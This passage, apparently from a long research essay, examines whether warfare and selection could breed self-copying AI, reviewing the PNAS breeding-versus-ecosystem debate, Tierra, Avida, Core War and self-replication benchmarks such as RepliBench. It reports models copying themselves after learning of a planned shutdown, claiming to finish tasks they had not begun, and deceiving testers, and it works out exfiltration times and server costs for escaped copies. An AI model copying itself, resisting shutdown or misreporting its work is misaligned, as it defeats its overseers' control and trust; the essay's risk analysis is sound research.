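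*Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of evolving physical robots, argues that robots with only an animal's intelligence could do significant harm because they have bodies. Robots that are weak individually could also make up for it through numbers and cooperation, as ants and wasps do.

Robotic Park is a poor way to breed soldiers, though, because it rewards robots for seizing a factory but not for taking orders. A robot that waited for a human command before firing would probably lose to one that didn't. An army could get most of the benefit by keeping the battles and removing the printers. Officers would watch the fights and decide which designs to build, much as breeders of fighting dogs decide which winners to mate.

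A sensible army therefore has little reason to build Robotic Park on purpose. It might end up with something similar by accident if it automated a factory, let the machines decide what to produce, and then lost contact with it in a long war. The factory would need a steady supply of parts and power with no people involved, which is far more than any army needs to field autonomous drones.

### Does breeding for intelligence erode control?

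Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They write that in an ecosystem scenario, where nobody controls the copying, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The Brighter Side of News reports that they consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but not safe.

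Their reason is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, whereas farmers selected plants and animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control their reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at getting through fences. Selecting for cognitive ability may erode control because more capable systems are better able to deceive people and escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the paper.

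They also raised three objections to Boudry and Friederich, which Boudry quotes and answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* First, they argue that AI development looks more like ecology than husbandry, because anyone can download, copy and modify open-weight models, and so many people are copying and selecting them. Second, selection happens in stages, so a company may select for docility while a later user selects for offensive capability. Third, AI systems already show some skill at deception, which makes it harder for breeders to tell which systems are safe.

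Boudry condensed his answers into a letter to PNAS titled "Domesticated, not feral". In response to the main argument, he wrote that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance arises only if someone programs it or through thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence itself.

The chess example is good evidence that skill need not bring a motive to escape. But Müller and colleagues also worry about the ability to escape, and chess is a poor comparison there because being good at chess doesn't help a program break into a computer. An army that breeds AI agents to enter enemy networks unnoticed selects for the skills those agents would need to evade its control. The army might still control them perfectly well, but a single failure of control would matter more.

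Boudry argues that people would still be breeding open-weight models even without a central plan, just as thousands of people bred dogs and crops. He also thinks a single selfish type is less likely to take over when breeders select for different traits. That is less reassuring in war, where the breeders face similar problems. Two enemies that jam each other's radios will both want drones that work without a radio link.

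He gives a similar answer about selection in stages, saying that if a criminal or an army selects AI for attack, people are still doing the selecting and the harm comes from their intentions. That is correct by definition, but a weapon's history would matter if it later escaped. A reader commenting under Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are not wolves, since they keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, and concluded that AI bred for docility would keep much of it after escaping. By the same reasoning, an escaped weapon would start out with the traits its army had bred into it.

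Boudry thinks that when language models seem deceptive, they are mostly continuing a story. A model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI produces text that fits the scenario. He adds that laboratories retrain models that appear deceptive, so such behaviour reduces a model's fitness.

### The reply, and a proposal for measuring the risk

In their reply, published on 2 July 2026, Müller and colleagues began with the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argued that controlled breeding can go wrong because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and such testing, which they call "phenotypic", may miss rare catastrophic failures.

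A breeder who is honest, careful and fully in control of production can still approve the wrong design, because tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a weapon turns on its own side once in every 10,000 missions, and an army tests it 1,000 times. The chance that the tests reveal nothing is 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90 per cent. If the army then flies 100,000 missions, it should expect about ten such failures.

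Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also judged by outward traits, and that precaution can do harm. He blames excessive fear of nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. In war, an army that delays a useful weapon may also lose battles. But a faulty weapon, unlike a badly bred dog, can be mass-produced.

Boudry also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. He argues that real deception serves an interest, and that a deployed model has none because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This fits poorly with his earlier point that laboratories weed out models that seem deceptive. If they do, a model's chance of leaving successors depends partly on whether they catch it deceiving them. Boudry can fairly say that this feedback is too weak and too recent to have produced a drive for self-preservation,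 but he would then be accepting that successful deception can affect a model's spread.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to make the distinction between breeding and ecosystem usable. In their view regulators should ask whether a system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. They would assess five properties:

1. whether it can copy itself or start new instances;
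2. whether its changes persist, for example in memories, tools or code;
3. whether it has a way to produce variation, such as rewriting its own code;
4. whether anything selects among the variants, including success at evading controls;
5. what it can reach, such as cloud computers, robots or an institution's own procedures.

A one-way attack drone with fixed software scores low on this list. Combat selects among drone designs, but the drone can't copy anything, change its code or pass on what it learned. A military software agent that rewrites its tools, keeps a memory and can rent cloud computers would score high on nearly every item, even if it never fires a weapon. By this measure, an inspector worried about reproductive autonomy should spend more time on an army's software agents than on its drones.

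Rana and Singh would also require developers to record the ancestry of each version, test whether it shuts down when told to, and stop it from deploying itself or acquiring cloud computers without supervision. Most of these requirements are prohibitions rather than measurements, and none sets a score above which a system is too evolvable. The scheme also depends on outsiders inspecting the systems, but an army at war has strong reason to keep its best software secret.

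By July 2026 both sides accepted that blind evolution of self-copying AI would be dangerous, and Boudry endorsed the proposal to ban the release of such agents. He thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because parasites need living hosts. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues point instead to cyanobacteria, microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. The two sides still disagree about how close an ecosystem scenario is and whether breeding for intelligence brings it closer, and neither side has measured either.

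### Weapons that survive by being destroyed

The PNAS exchange was about AI in general. In war, an army may prefer weapons that don't return from their missions, which is one consideration in the critics' favor.

Suppose a drone costs *c*, hits its target on a fraction *p* of its sorties, and survives each sortie with probability *s*. On average it flies 1/(1 − *s*) sorties before the enemy destroys it, so

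$$\text{hits per unit of money} = \frac{p}{c\,(1-s)}$$

A hypothetical reusable drone costs ten units, hits its target on half its sorties and survives 80 per cent of them. It flies five sorties on average and scores 2.5 hits, or 0.25 hits per unit of money. A one-way munition that costs one unit and hits 30 per cent of the time scores 0.30 hits per unit. An army that wants the most hits for its money will buy the munition. The reusable drone becomes the better buy only if its survival rate rises above about 83 per cent.

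So when factories make the copies, a machine's survival helps its design spread only if that survival gives the army more for its money. If a munition veered away from its target to save itself, it would score fewer hits, and the army would order fewer of them. This is a difficulty for the view that war will produce machines that try to preserve themselves.

However, a lineage can persist even when its individual members don't. When a munition explodes, it destroys one copy of its guidance program, but the army still has the original, so the design could persist for decades through millions of expendable copies. The argument also applies poorly to the software that plans attacks and coordinates the fleet. An army wants that software to keep running when the enemy tries to shut it down, so it has reason to build in backups and resistance to interference. These features threaten the army only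 if the software can't distinguish its owner from the enemy, or if the owner is no longer there to give orders.

Loss of command also removes the advantage of making munitions expendable. Once orders stop, no one replaces a weapon that destroys itself, so the only weapons left are those the army didn't use or could recover. These survivors still have no means of reproducing, and even a store of reusable drones would shrink with every sortie.

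### Loyalty within an army

War might also favor machines that are loyal to their own side. The economists Choi and Bowles (2007) made a similar argument about people in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. They simulated groups whose members could be altruistic, meaning that they helped their own group even though it left them worse off, and parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders. Under conditions like those of early humans, the two traits could spread only together, because hostility led to wars and altruism helped groups win them. Bowles (2009) then used archaeological and ethnographic records to estimate how many hunter-gatherers died in conflicts between groups. He concluded that these deaths were common enough for altruism to spread even when it left altruists considerably worse off.

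Other researchers dispute the history. Fry and Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers. Lone individuals committed more than half of them, and most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes and similar causes rather than war. There is also a theoretical objection, which is that a selfish member of a brave group shares in its victories without taking the risks, and so tends to leave more offspring than its braver companions. Migration further weakens selection between groups by mixing them until they differ little.

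With machines, the theoretical objection depends on who does the copying. Suppose two armies have 100 AI agents each, with 80 loyal agents in army A and 40 in army B, so 60 per cent of all agents are loyal. Army A wins a campaign and expands its force by half, while army B loses half its agents. If A copies its agents in their existing proportions and B's losses are also proportional, A ends up with 120 loyal agents and 30 disloyal ones, and B with 20 and 30. The loyal share across both armies rises to 70 per cent.

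Now suppose that before the campaign, each disloyal agent makes one unauthorised copy of itself. A ends up with 120 loyal and 60 disloyal agents, and B with 20 and 60. The loyal share falls to 54 per cent, even though the more loyal army won. If each army counts as an individual, the Price equation shows that selection between the armies adds 7.7 percentage points to the loyal share, and change within them subtracts 13.8.

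*Evolutionary Connectionism*, a paper on how biological organisation evolves, explains that when the parts of a whole can no longer replicate independently, differences in fitness among them shrink, and selection can act on the whole instead. If an army controls all copying, its machines can't replicate independently from the start. Selection for loyalty could therefore work better on machines than it did on people.

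This also has limits. In the example, the loyal share can't rise above army A's 80 per cent unless A changes. Armies copy each other's successful systems, which reduces the differences between them. If A wins outright, no rival army remains, and any unauthorised copying within A will gradually reduce loyalty. If A's command collapses, nobody will be able to call off its agents by relying on their loyalty to A. They may go on attacking the old enemy, because they recognise their own side by who attacks that enemy.

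### The army and its machines as one unit

Selection might act on the army and its machines together. Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, has explored a similar possibility for humanity in general. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he considers whether humans are undergoing another major transition, and emphasizes transitions that create a new, higher-level unit of selection. He and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI could grow so dependent on each other that selection would act on the two together. The institute's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares the idea to the fusion of two microbes that led to complex cells. The institute describes the idea as still speculative.

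An army and its machines already depend on each other to some extent. Soldiers who rely on drones are in danger without them, and the drones need people to build, repair and supply them. A machine that harmed its own army would tend to disappear along with it. On this view, war would select for machines that keep their armies alive, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks fears.

Armies make poor Darwinian individuals. A war usually involves only a few of them, so luck and geography can decide which survives. Armies also don't have offspring in any clear sense, which is why Boudry and Friederich list empires and human societies among the marginal cases. Soldiers have children whether or not their army wins. The machines fit the idea of an army as a Darwinian individual better than the soldiers do, since they can't reproduce outside the army.

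Belonging to a larger unit also wouldn't necessarily protect its members. A body sheds skin cells all the time, and an ant colony can survive the loss of many workers. If selection acted on armies as a whole, it could favor one that gave more and more of its work to machines and needed few people. The army, and perhaps the machines, would persist while the people in it became steadily less important.

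Loss of command would also break the common fate that this argument depends on. Most of the machines would fail without people to repair them, but a program that could copy itself onto other computers would no longer need the army to survive. It would resemble a cancer, in which cells that once reproduced only for the good of the body start multiplying whether or not the body benefits. Unlike most cancers, though, a program that had spread to other networks could outlive the army it came from.

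## Experiments with programs that evolve

No one has yet observed a program that kept running after the army it came from was gone. But since about 1990, researchers have run experiments in which programs copy themselves and compete inside simulated computers. The researchers can follow thousands of generations and then read the code of the most successful programs. These experiments give the most direct evidence of how selection changes software that copies itself.

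### Tierra

The best known of these simulated computers is Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) presented it as an attempt to create life, not merely simulate it. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote the first program by hand. This "ancestor" was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. He put one in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions and let it run.

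The simulator gave each program a small slice of processor time in turn. A program could write only in its own block of memory and in one more block reserved for its offspring, but it could read and run any program's code. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, roughly the oldest first, though errors moved a program up the queue. Without the reaper, Ray told the university's Messenger, the programs would live forever and leave no room for new ones. The simulator also introduced mutations by flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and another for every 10,000 executed.

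The ancestor needed a little over 800 steps to copy itself. After about 400,000 steps the memory held some 375 programs, and parasites typically appeared within the first few million. To see how they worked, it helps to know how a Tierra program finds its own parts. Short patterns of 0s and 1s serve as markers. In the ancestor, 1111 marks the beginning, 1100 the copying routine and 1110 the end. When a program calls a routine, the simulator searches outwards for the nearest matching marker, even if that marker lies in another program. The first parasite arose like this:

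1. A mutation changed the marker on a program's copying routine from 1100 to 1110, which is the marker for the end.
2. When the program measured its own length, the search for its end stopped there, so it came out at 45 instructions instead of 80.
3. Its offspring therefore received only the first 45 instructions, which did not include the copying routine.
4. When the offspring called the copying routine, the simulator found no such marker inside it and searched the surrounding memory. If a complete program lay close enough, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, the search found that program's routine.
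5. The parasite's processor then ran the neighbour's routine. The routine copies whatever address and length the processor is holding, and these were the parasite's own, so it produced another parasite.

The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space and were little more than half their size. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed, their errors accumulated and the reaper removed them. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as those of predators and prey do.

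Selection in Tierra favored programs that got copied, whether or not they could copy themselves. The parasite had lost the ability to copy itself and did better without it. A weapon that an army's factory reproduces could likewise do better without that ability.

An arms race followed. Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame their resistance. Next, programs that Ray called hyper-parasites evolved. When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine did not return control. It replaced the address and length in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's, so the processor made hyper-parasites from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. The memory filled with closely related programs, including some of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheaters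 of 27 instructions then appeared between these cooperating neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the next.

Nobody chose these winners, but Ray's settings strongly influenced which programs won. When every program got an equal slice of time, short programs did best. When he gave larger programs more time, one run produced programs more than 23,000 instructions long. Under a rule that favored neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed near the ancestor's for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions within one or two million steps. So even without a breeder, whoever builds the environment still decides which traits are favored.

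Competition also didn't always leave a single kind of program. In one test, Ray switched off mutation and started with programs of 20 sizes. After 30 million steps, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million steps. In two other runs, every program died. The programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, and Ray suspected that hardly any could still copy themselves accurately.

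Ray used a simulated computer partly because he feared that evolution in real machine code could produce viruses or worms whose changing code made them hard to eradicate. He also thought the danger might be moot, since ordinary machine code is "brittle" and almost any random change breaks it. He had designed Tierra's language to survive mutation. Brittleness was a serious obstacle in 1991, but it applies to random changes, and a language model doesn't edit code at random.

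### Avida, where useful work pays for copying

The feature article *Digital Evolution* reports that the physicist Christoph Adami regarded Tierra as a proof of concept and wanted a version he could use like a laboratory culture of bacteria. In 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Avida's main addition is that programs earn extra processor time by performing tasks the researchers choose, such as adding two numbers. The programs still copy themselves one instruction at a time, and *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes how a copying error replaces the right instruction with a randomly chosen one.

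Avida lies between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, because people decide which abilities to reward but not which programs reproduce. An army that allotted computing power to self-copying agents according to their usefulness would be in a similar position. Suppose a task takes up 10 per cent of a program's time, and the reward is 50 per cent more computing time. The program then has 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times as much time for copying as a rival that skips the task. If the reward is only 5 per cent, it has 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as much, and the rival copies itself faster. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* states that the faster replicator under the prevailing conditions comes to dominate. Useful work therefore spreads only while it helps a program copy itself faster.

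Avida's designers could also prevent some kinds of program from evolving. Avida has parasite-like programs that take processor time from their hosts, but *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into them. In Tierra, free-living programs evolved into parasites within a few million steps. But such control depends on correct software. Adami recalled running early versions of Avida overnight and finding in the morning that a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction.

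### Self-copying from random code

Ray started with a hand-written program that could already copy itself, and so did Adami's group. Anyone who expects war to produce self-copying systems has to explain where the first one would come from, so it matters how easily self-copying arises when nobody writes it in.

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that began with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. The researchers treated each string as a program in a language where only ten of the 256 possible characters are instructions. In each round they joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and separated the halves again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner. The researchers set no goal and deleted nothing, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.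 This happened about as often when they turned random mutation off.

When the researchers planted a self-copying program they had written, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs, because other programs or mutations often destroyed it first. Better copiers sometimes replaced the programs that did spread. In a simulation of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, the first programs to spread copied themselves a couple of characters at a time, and programs that used the chip's instructions for copying whole stretches of memory later replaced them.

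The 2024 paper attributed the first copiers to interaction between programs. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google group, revised this explanation. They built a detector that recognises a self-copier as soon as it appears, whereas the earlier team had noticed copiers only once they had taken over. They then counted how many programs they had to test before finding a self-copier.

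| Method of search | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Letting the programs run on one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, every character equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, using the mix of characters that interacting programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random strings, half of the characters instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, plus a character that helps to align the copy | 94,000 |

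With a suitable mix of characters, self-copiers arose faster by chance than through interaction between programs, but they could not spread without interaction. When Knierim and colleagues prevented programs from assembling longer strings out of pieces they had copied earlier, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

These odds depend heavily on how short a working copier can be. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote was 60 characters long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Copiers did not appear by themselves in either version, even after billions of executions, though a planted one quickly spread. The chance that 25 random characters match one particular string is 1 in 256<sup>25</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>. Many different strings might work, so the real odds are better, but they get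 worse very quickly with length.

No AI system will begin copying itself through this sort of accident, because the code and data it would have to copy are many millions of times longer than the programs in these experiments. Someone would have to design it to do so, or an agent would have to do so on its own initiative. Copying might then spread easily, as it did in the SUBLEQ experiment when copiers were planted in a world that had never produced one.

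### Neural networks that copy their own description

The programs described so far were too simple to learn anything. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) used small neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI. Each network had a "genotype" of 100 bits, which described its layers and training settings. In every generation, each network learned from scratch to recognise handwritten digits and to copy strings of 100 bits. It then copied its own genotype, and any mistakes became mutations. Its accuracy on 3,000 new digits determined its expected number of offspring. Offspring died if their mutations produced code that wouldn't run.

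The main experiment maintained 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. At first, the average network made between two and seven errors each time it copied its genotype. By the last 500 generations it made 0.04, a 175-fold improvement on the starting rate. Much of this improvement came from a heritable setting that divided training effort between the two tasks. Some of the variants that spread made 1.8 to 13 per cent fewer copying errors but lost 0.01 to 0.07 per cent of their accuracy on digits.

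The experimenters rewarded only digit recognition, but accurate copying evolved too, because a network whose offspring are broken leaves few descendants, however well it recognizes digits. This is good evidence that selection will improve copying in learning systems that copy themselves, even if they become slightly worse at the job people want done. An army would not see this effect in weapons it builds in a factory, because those weapons don't copy themselves.

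The networks had very little independence, though. They output a string of 100 bits, and the researchers' software did everything else, including turning that string into a working network, finding a processor for it and training it. Shvartzman and Ram also chose the ancestor from several candidates because it had the most viable descendants in a trial. Each generation took 17.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, so 6,000 generations would take about 73 days. Generations can be much shorter for tiny programs and are far longer for systems that need extensive training.

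### Core War

In Core War, a game from 1984, players write short programs called warriors that fight in a shared circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn, any warrior can overwrite any cell, and the last one running wins. A warrior's process (one running thread of its code) stops if it reaches a certain instruction, so a common tactic is to scatter that instruction through the memory. Other warriors search for their enemies before attacking, or copy their own code to several places.

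In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run to stay in the same place and whom biologists use as a metaphor for arms races. In each round, the language model proposed changes to existing warriors, the simulator tested the new versions in battle, and an algorithm kept the best warrior of each behavioural type. The round's champion then joined the opponents for the next round.

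The score rewarded both survival and killing. In a battle between two warriors, two points were spread evenly over the length of the battle and split equally between the warriors still running. If one died halfway through, it got half a point and the survivor got one and a half.

The researchers evolved a specialist warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. As a group, these specialists beat or tied 96.3 per cent of the human-written warriors, but on average each one beat or tied only 27.9 per cent. In 96 runs of many rounds each, warriors evolved against a series of new opponents became steadily better against human-written programs they had never faced, even when each new warrior fought only the latest champion. The paper includes the code of an evolved warrior that beat 80 per cent of the human-written ones.

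The warriors also came to behave more alike. Champions from separate runs increasingly did well or badly against the same opponents, while their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak, showing up only in statistics over many runs, and by the paper's estimate full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. If wars work the same way, an enemy who keeps changing would push an army towards versatile weapons, and rival armies might end up with weapons that act alike but share no parts.

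The highest-scoring warriors ran many processes at once. An opponent has to stop every process, so a warrior with hundreds is hard to kill. That counts as persistence, but the researchers had made survival part of the score.

It is less clear whether self-copying spread. One of the warriors in the paper combines copying with bombing, and Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, lists "targeted self-replication" among the tactics on its *Digital Red Queen* page. But Kumar and colleagues did not measure how common self-copying was or whether it increased. The best warriors tended to use little of the memory, which suggests that copying themselves widely was not the main reason they won. Starting another process also differs from self-copying, because many processes can run a single copy of the code.

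In *Digital Red Queen*, a warrior that filled the memory with copies of itself left no successors by doing so, because the simulator cleared the memory after each battle. The algorithm decided which warriors to keep, and the language model wrote the next versions. In this respect the experiment resembles military procurement, where an office reorders the weapons that won. It is the closest experiment to selection by combat, and it gives some support to the view that combat favors weapons that are versatile and hard to stop. It has almost no bearing on whether combat favors weapons that reproduce on their own.

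It does weaken Ray's point about brittle code. The warriors the language model wrote at the first attempt beat only 1.7 per cent of the human-written ones on average, but its edits were good enough for selection to build on. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark predicts that broad competitive pressure of this kind will improve real AI systems too, alongside the work of human developers. His prediction does not require the systems to copy themselves.

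### Agents that rewrite themselves for a test

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let AI agents edit their own code. Each new version had to solve programming problems, and the agents produced later versions by modifying earlier ones kept in an archive. The score on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

These agents did more to produce their successors than the Core War warriors, which an outside model rewrote, but they had no more control over how many successors they left. People had picked the tests, and the researchers' software ran them and chose the parents, so an agent that secretly copied itself elsewhere would have gained nothing in the archive. Software can therefore modify itself without controlling its own reproduction. An army could let its software redesign itself and still control which version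 it deployed, provided that its tests measured what the army cared about.

### What a real war would not provide

In experiments with very different programming languages and rules, selection on self-copying programs favored whatever got them copied. That result is solid and supports the claim that an AI system able to copy itself freely would evolve to do so more effectively. Its relevance to war depends on how freely AI systems could copy themselves during one.

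Copying was very easy in these worlds. Ray's laptop ran about 12 million Tierra steps an hour, enough for nearly 15,000 copies of the ancestor, and Tierra's operating system gave every new program a block of memory and a processor of its own. A program in a real war would have to find a computer, get past the owner's defences and keep running there.

The simulations also had no one trying to stop programs from copying themselves, whereas the owners of a real network would. Ray's reaper removed programs for being old or faulty, but never for having too many offspring. Tierra's immune hosts and the parasites that got past their immunity show that programs can evolve under attack from one another, but neither hosts nor parasites could reset the machine, as a network's owners could.

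Intelligence also wasn't reliably an advantage. Short programs won in Tierra whenever all programs got equal processor time. In Coreworld, an earlier simulation that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, self-copying programs just two instructions long often took over, while a more complex one that the researchers planted died out because of its own copying errors. None of these programs could plan, so they can't show how selection would act on agents that can.

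An experiment that matches the claim more closely is feasible. Kumar and colleagues, whose own method produces one champion at a time, suggest letting many agents evolve in a shared ecosystem. If the surviving warriors also made their own successors, and a defender could spend resources to delete them, researchers could measure how few resources copying must use before it works better than waiting for the next order.

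## Whether AI systems and machines can reproduce themselves

In Tierra, the simulator gave every new program its own memory and processor, but an AI system in the real world has to obtain these itself. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and an agent also needs the program that connects the model to its tools. To reproduce, the agent must copy all of this onto another computer powerful enough to run it, start the copy and keep it running. War can't select for self-reproducing AI unless some AI systems can already do this, at least badly.

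### Four skills, tested separately

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests these abilities one at a time. AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, divides reproduction into four skills. An agent must obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new computers, and stay there without people regaining control. The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks. In one, the agent signs up for a cloud-computing account. In another, it must set up copies of itself across a network, and the testers check whether a copy can do the same. AISI ran the tests in isolation and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment firms and cloud providers.

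The best of the seven leading models that AISI tested scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time scores about 52 per cent (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.52). The measure suits a program that can keep trying unnoticed, but on a guarded network the first failure may alert the owner.

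Every model failed an identity check that required a fake selfie and a matching identity card. Models also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. The scores may understate what the models could do, because some failures had little to do with ability. In these cases, models reported finishing tasks they had not begun, or refused to continue after identifying the environment as simulated.

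AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. They were good at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves and staying installed. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best would probably score higher.

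AISI claims that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't reproduce itself, but doesn't treat passing them all as proof that it can. The benchmark is also designed for an agent that starts with nothing. An army that runs agents on its own servers has already given them weights, computing power and valid accounts, so an agent that got out of control there could skip much of what the benchmark tests.

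### Copies made to order

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole process of self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They built 32 agents around different models, mostly ones whose weights anyone can download. An agent that uses a model on a company's server can copy its own program but not the model, so the company could stop every copy by switching off the server.

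Each agent ran in a container, a kind of lightweight virtual machine, on a server with eight graphics processors. The researchers told it to create a running copy of itself in a second container on the same server, and gave it the login details. The agent had to work out the remaining steps:

1. log in and obtain the second container;
2. transfer its weights and its program;
3. install the software they needed, including packages that the researchers had deliberately left off the list;
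4. start the model, then the agent program.

A trial succeeded if both were running in the second container and the copy answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials, and two of them succeeded seven times. An agent whose model had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), small enough for a good personal computer, succeeded three times. In one successful run, the agent began with a vague three-step plan and took 32 steps, working out along the way which script would start its model. Agents with better general abilities succeeded more often (correlation 0.69).

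Ten trials are too few to show that an agent cannot copy itself. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten trials about one time in 18, so some of the 21 agents that never succeeded may have been able to do it.

People disagree about whether this counts as self-reproduction. The agents carried out the copying, but a person decided on it, so the experiment doesn't show agents choosing to reproduce on their own. However, Pan and colleagues also report some copying that nobody had explicitly ordered, in a scenario where the agent learned of a planned shutdown. The task was also easier than a real escape would be, since the agent had a password and a suitable machine, and nobody was trying to stop it. It had to copy files from one container to another and start a program, which is routine work for a programmer.

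Another objection is that a model could meet the definition of self-replication without doing anything. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an earlier paper on two models, required a copy that has the same functions as the original, keeps running and is separate from it. An ordinary computer virus carrying a language model could produce such copies. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a milestone in intelligence. But it makes no difference to natural selection whether the model or the virus does the copying, because both get copied, and a model that helped the virus spread would leave more successors.

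The absence of defences is now a weaker objection, because Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that some current AI models can copy themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues argue that such abilities allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. For that to happen, each generation of copies would also have to last long enough on other people's computers to make the next.

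### What a copy costs

A large model might have one trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about 2.2 hours. To run at a useful speed, the copy needs all of its parameters in the memory of accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models. The server in the Fudan experiment had eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. The parameters alone would fill 13 of these, and a working model needs extra memory for the text it is processing.

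Smaller models are much easier to move. The middle row of the table is for a model the size of the largest one that Pan and colleagues tested.

| Parameters | Size at one byte each | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 20 megabits a second | 80-gigabyte accelerators for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 14 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 1.6 hours | 1 |
| 123 billion | 123 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 14 hours | 2 |
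| 1 trillion | 1,000 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days | 13 |

Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the size again but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The 14-billion-parameter model then takes up 7 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card.

A model's size affects how easily its copies can hide. If an owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, copying out the largest model in the table takes 100 days, and the smallest about a day and a half. The large model also needs a data-centre server, and whoever pays for the server is likely to notice unauthorized use. The small one could run on an ordinary office or gaming computer, but it may not be capable enough to copy itself. In the Fudan experiment, no agent succeeded if its model scored below 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. Selection among self-copying agents might therefore favor the smallest model that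 can still copy itself, and that size falls as engineers make small models more capable.

The time it takes to send the files would not limit growth for long. If every copy of the trillion-parameter model sent out another as soon as it was running, ten doublings would take 22 hours and produce 1,024 copies, which would need more than 13,000 accelerators. Finding that many free accelerators is far harder than sending the data. If a copy needs a week on average to find its next server, and defenders wipe each server after five days on average, the population shrinks however fast the network is.

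An agent could also rent its servers. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour for each accelerator, a copy of the large model costs about $19,000 a month and a copy of the small one about $1,500. Each copy would have to earn or steal at least that much to cover its rent, and more to fund further copies. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, initially thought that agents might struggle to find the money, but then concluded that there don't seem to be decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying until they match thousands or millions of people. The failed identity checks in RepliBench are some evidence against this, though AISI expected better image generators to improve the models' results.

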